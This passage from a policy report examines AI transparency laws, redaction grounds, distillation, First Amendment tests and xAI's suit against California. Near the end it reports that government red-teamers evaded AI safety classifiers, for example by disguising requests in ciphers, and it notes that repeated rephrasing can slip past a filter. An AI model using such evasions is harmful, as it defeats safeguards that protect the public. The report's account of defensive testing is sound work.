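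Illinois's auditors, by contrast, will see the full text starting in 2028, as the EU's AI Office does for companies that sign the Code of Practice.

### Trade secrets and copying through outputs

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Suppose Corvane, the invented developer from earlier sections, spends $200 million on failed experiments before it finds a training method that halves the computing power it needs. Publishing one paragraph about the method would reveal it to every rival, including any secret project, and Corvane would have less reason to pay for more research like this.

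Keeping an embarrassing fact secret can also be valuable. If customers would leave after learning that Corvane's engineers check only 5 percent of the changes its AI agents make, a lawyer could call that figure a trade secret. A better test is what a rival could do with the information. A rival could use the training method to build better models, but could do little with the 5 percent figure except mention it in advertising.

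A developer that keeps its methods secret may still lose its lead, because rivals can also learn from its model's answers. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights, code or training data. American developers have accused Chinese companies of copying their models this way, and the US government made the same accusation in September 2026.

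Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Developers also use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

If the accusations are true, American companies lost some of their lead through their own products, even though they kept most of their methods private. Those methods are still worth protecting, because a model's answers don't reveal how to train it cheaply or how to build its successor. But defences against distillation can make models harder to study. When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, so outside researchers couldn't read it either.

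### Theft, dangerous details and privacy

Developers have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and could use an account of where the company stores the weights and who can reach them to plan the theft. But a company with poor security has even more reason to redact that account than one with good security, and readers can't tell the two apart. A developer can avoid this problem by publishing the result of a security test instead of the design of its defences. For instance, it could report that a hired team spent six weeks trying to reach the weights and failed.

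Developers should be most cautious about publishing details that could help someone cause harm, because nobody can withdraw them after publication and a single malicious reader may be enough to cause that harm. Such details include the laboratory advice a model gave during a biological test and the wording that got a request past its filters. A developer abuses this reason for secrecy when it also withholds the test results.

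CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a policy group's guide to California's training-data law, argues that removing dangerous training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Without some disclosure about the data, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done this. The company could say that it removed research on making viruses more contagious without listing the papers.

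Privacy differs from the other grounds for secrecy because it mainly protects people outside the company. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and business plans, and a detailed incident report can identify a victim without giving a name. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, the first version of the state's law, listed employee and customer privacy as a separate ground. The final law doesn't, though companies can still redact information that privacy laws protect. Privacy is a good reason not to publish customers' conversations, but a poor reason to hide how many of them set off a bioweapons filter last month, unless the number is small enough to identify a particular customer.

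### One passage, redacted two ways

Suppose Corvane publishes this passage in the risk report for a new model:

> In January we asked 80 volunteers without laboratory training to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Fourteen of the 40 who used our model produced a workable plan, compared with 3 of the 40 who used only the internet. The model's most useful advice was *(removed for public safety: four sentences of laboratory instructions)*. Our filter blocks 91 percent of such requests but misses those that *(removed for public safety: a way around the filter, which we expect to fix by April)*. Our framework requires stronger safeguards if the model more than doubles the success rate.

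Corvane could instead publish this:

> In January we tested whether our model could help volunteers plan how to produce a dangerous virus. *(Removed for public safety.)* Our filter blocks most such requests. *(Removed to protect trade secrets.)* We concluded that the model was safe to release under our framework.

The first version removes the instructions but keeps the result, so readers can work out that the model multiplied the success rate by almost five (14 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.7), see that Corvane's own rule requires stronger safeguards, and ask whether Corvane has added them. The second version removes the numbers that would lead them to ask. Knowing how many volunteers succeeded wouldn't help anyone make a virus, so public safety doesn't justify hiding that number.

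The second version probably breaks the New York and California laws because it doesn't describe the character of what is missing. Corvane could fix that by adding the words "detailed test results". An outsider would then struggle to prove the redaction was unnecessary.

Published numbers can occasionally help an attacker. A filter that blocks 91 percent of requests lets through about one in eleven, and knowing this might encourage a determined person to keep rephrasing. But that person could estimate the rate by trying, while most readers would have to rely on Corvane's report.

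A company can also leave something out without saying so, and readers may never suspect it. In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had disclosed using only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period to train its AI. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta may have an explanation, and the plaintiffs could press for one in court, which readers of a risk report can't do.

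### When the government makes a company speak

American companies can also object to disclosure rules under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak. In 1943, the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. A law that makes a company publish facts about its product also compels speech, but courts often judge such laws more leniently.

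Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must have a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
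- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case, covers factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures that aren't unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

It has been harder to predict which test a court will apply since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient one to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a required warning about carrying mobile phones in a pocket. But it later blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, partly because the law required businesses to give opinions about harmful content.

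AB 2013, California's training-data law, mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as when they collected their data. SB 53 is more open to legal challenge because it makes developers publish judgements about catastrophic risk, much as the blocked law did with risks to children. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and describe their own procedures, and the judges in the social media case suggested that a state could require companies to publish policies they already have. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's view of contested issues. Giving developers this freedom makes their safety frameworks hard to compare, but it may help the laws survive in court.

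### xAI's suit against California

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims:

- The law takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets.
- The law compels it to speak.
- The law is too vague, partly because it doesn't define "dataset".

xAI posted a limited summary of its training data the next day but argued that full compliance would require more. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

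*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that trade secrets can count as property if the owner could reasonably expect to keep them confidential. AB 2013 covers models released as far back as 2022, before the law existed, which could help xAI's property claim. But Judge Bernal found the claim too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, according to *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026).

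OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partners' data, users' data and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate year the company began collecting. This information would be of very little use to a rival. If California accepts such general summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law destroys a valuable secret.

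xAI came closer on compelled speech. Judge Bernal thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. In the extracts that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces, he finds a "distinct possibility" that xAI will win this claim, but not a likelihood. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California demands more than it needs. He was less impressed by the vagueness claim, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

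xAI's appeal reached oral argument at the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. The company wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end.

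The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether to temporarily suspend enforcement of AB 2013 against xAI, but its reasoning could affect other laws. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on compelled speech could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. SB 53, for instance, lets companies redact trade secrets, unlike AB 2013, the law xAI is challenging. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting the state, expects the courts to favour California.

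No developer appears to have sued over those three frontier laws so far.

### The cost of showing evidence to fewer people

Lawmakers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public might see that a safeguard failed a test, a regulator might see how often it failed, and a vetted evaluator might try to break the safeguard. A law requiring confidential reports may also be easier to defend in court. Judge Bernal distinguished AB 2013, which makes companies address the public directly, from laws that make them report to the government.

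Vetted evaluators can find faults that would be dangerous to publish. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, including disguising requests in ciphers, which the companies used to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing these weaknesses before the companies had fixed them would have helped attackers.

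The drawback is that fewer readers will find fewer mistakes. Suppose a safety case contains a subtle error that each qualified reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing, independently of the others. A team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would have about a 26 percent chance of catching it:

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26

With 100 readers, the chance that at least one notices the error would be more than 99 percent. Six evaluators could match that only if each had about a 57 percent chance of noticing it. Better access and more time would help them, but people who trained together or work for the same organization may miss the same errors.

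A regulator that receives confidential evidence may have few people who can assess it. New York's office must limit access to reports on internal models to authorized staff. It may share them with other government bodies, but the RAISE Act does not provide for showing them to independent scientists.

If developers published some of the withheld evidence later, some of the people denied it at first could read it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to its public ones, then tell everyone after a short delay. New York and California require companies to keep redacted text for five years but never require them to publish it, even after the reason for secrecy has gone. A law could similarly delay publication of redacted text by giving each redaction an expiry date and requiring the company to justify any extension.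 Corvane would then have to publish the way around its filter some time after fixing the flaw, but could keep the laboratory instructions secret indefinitely.
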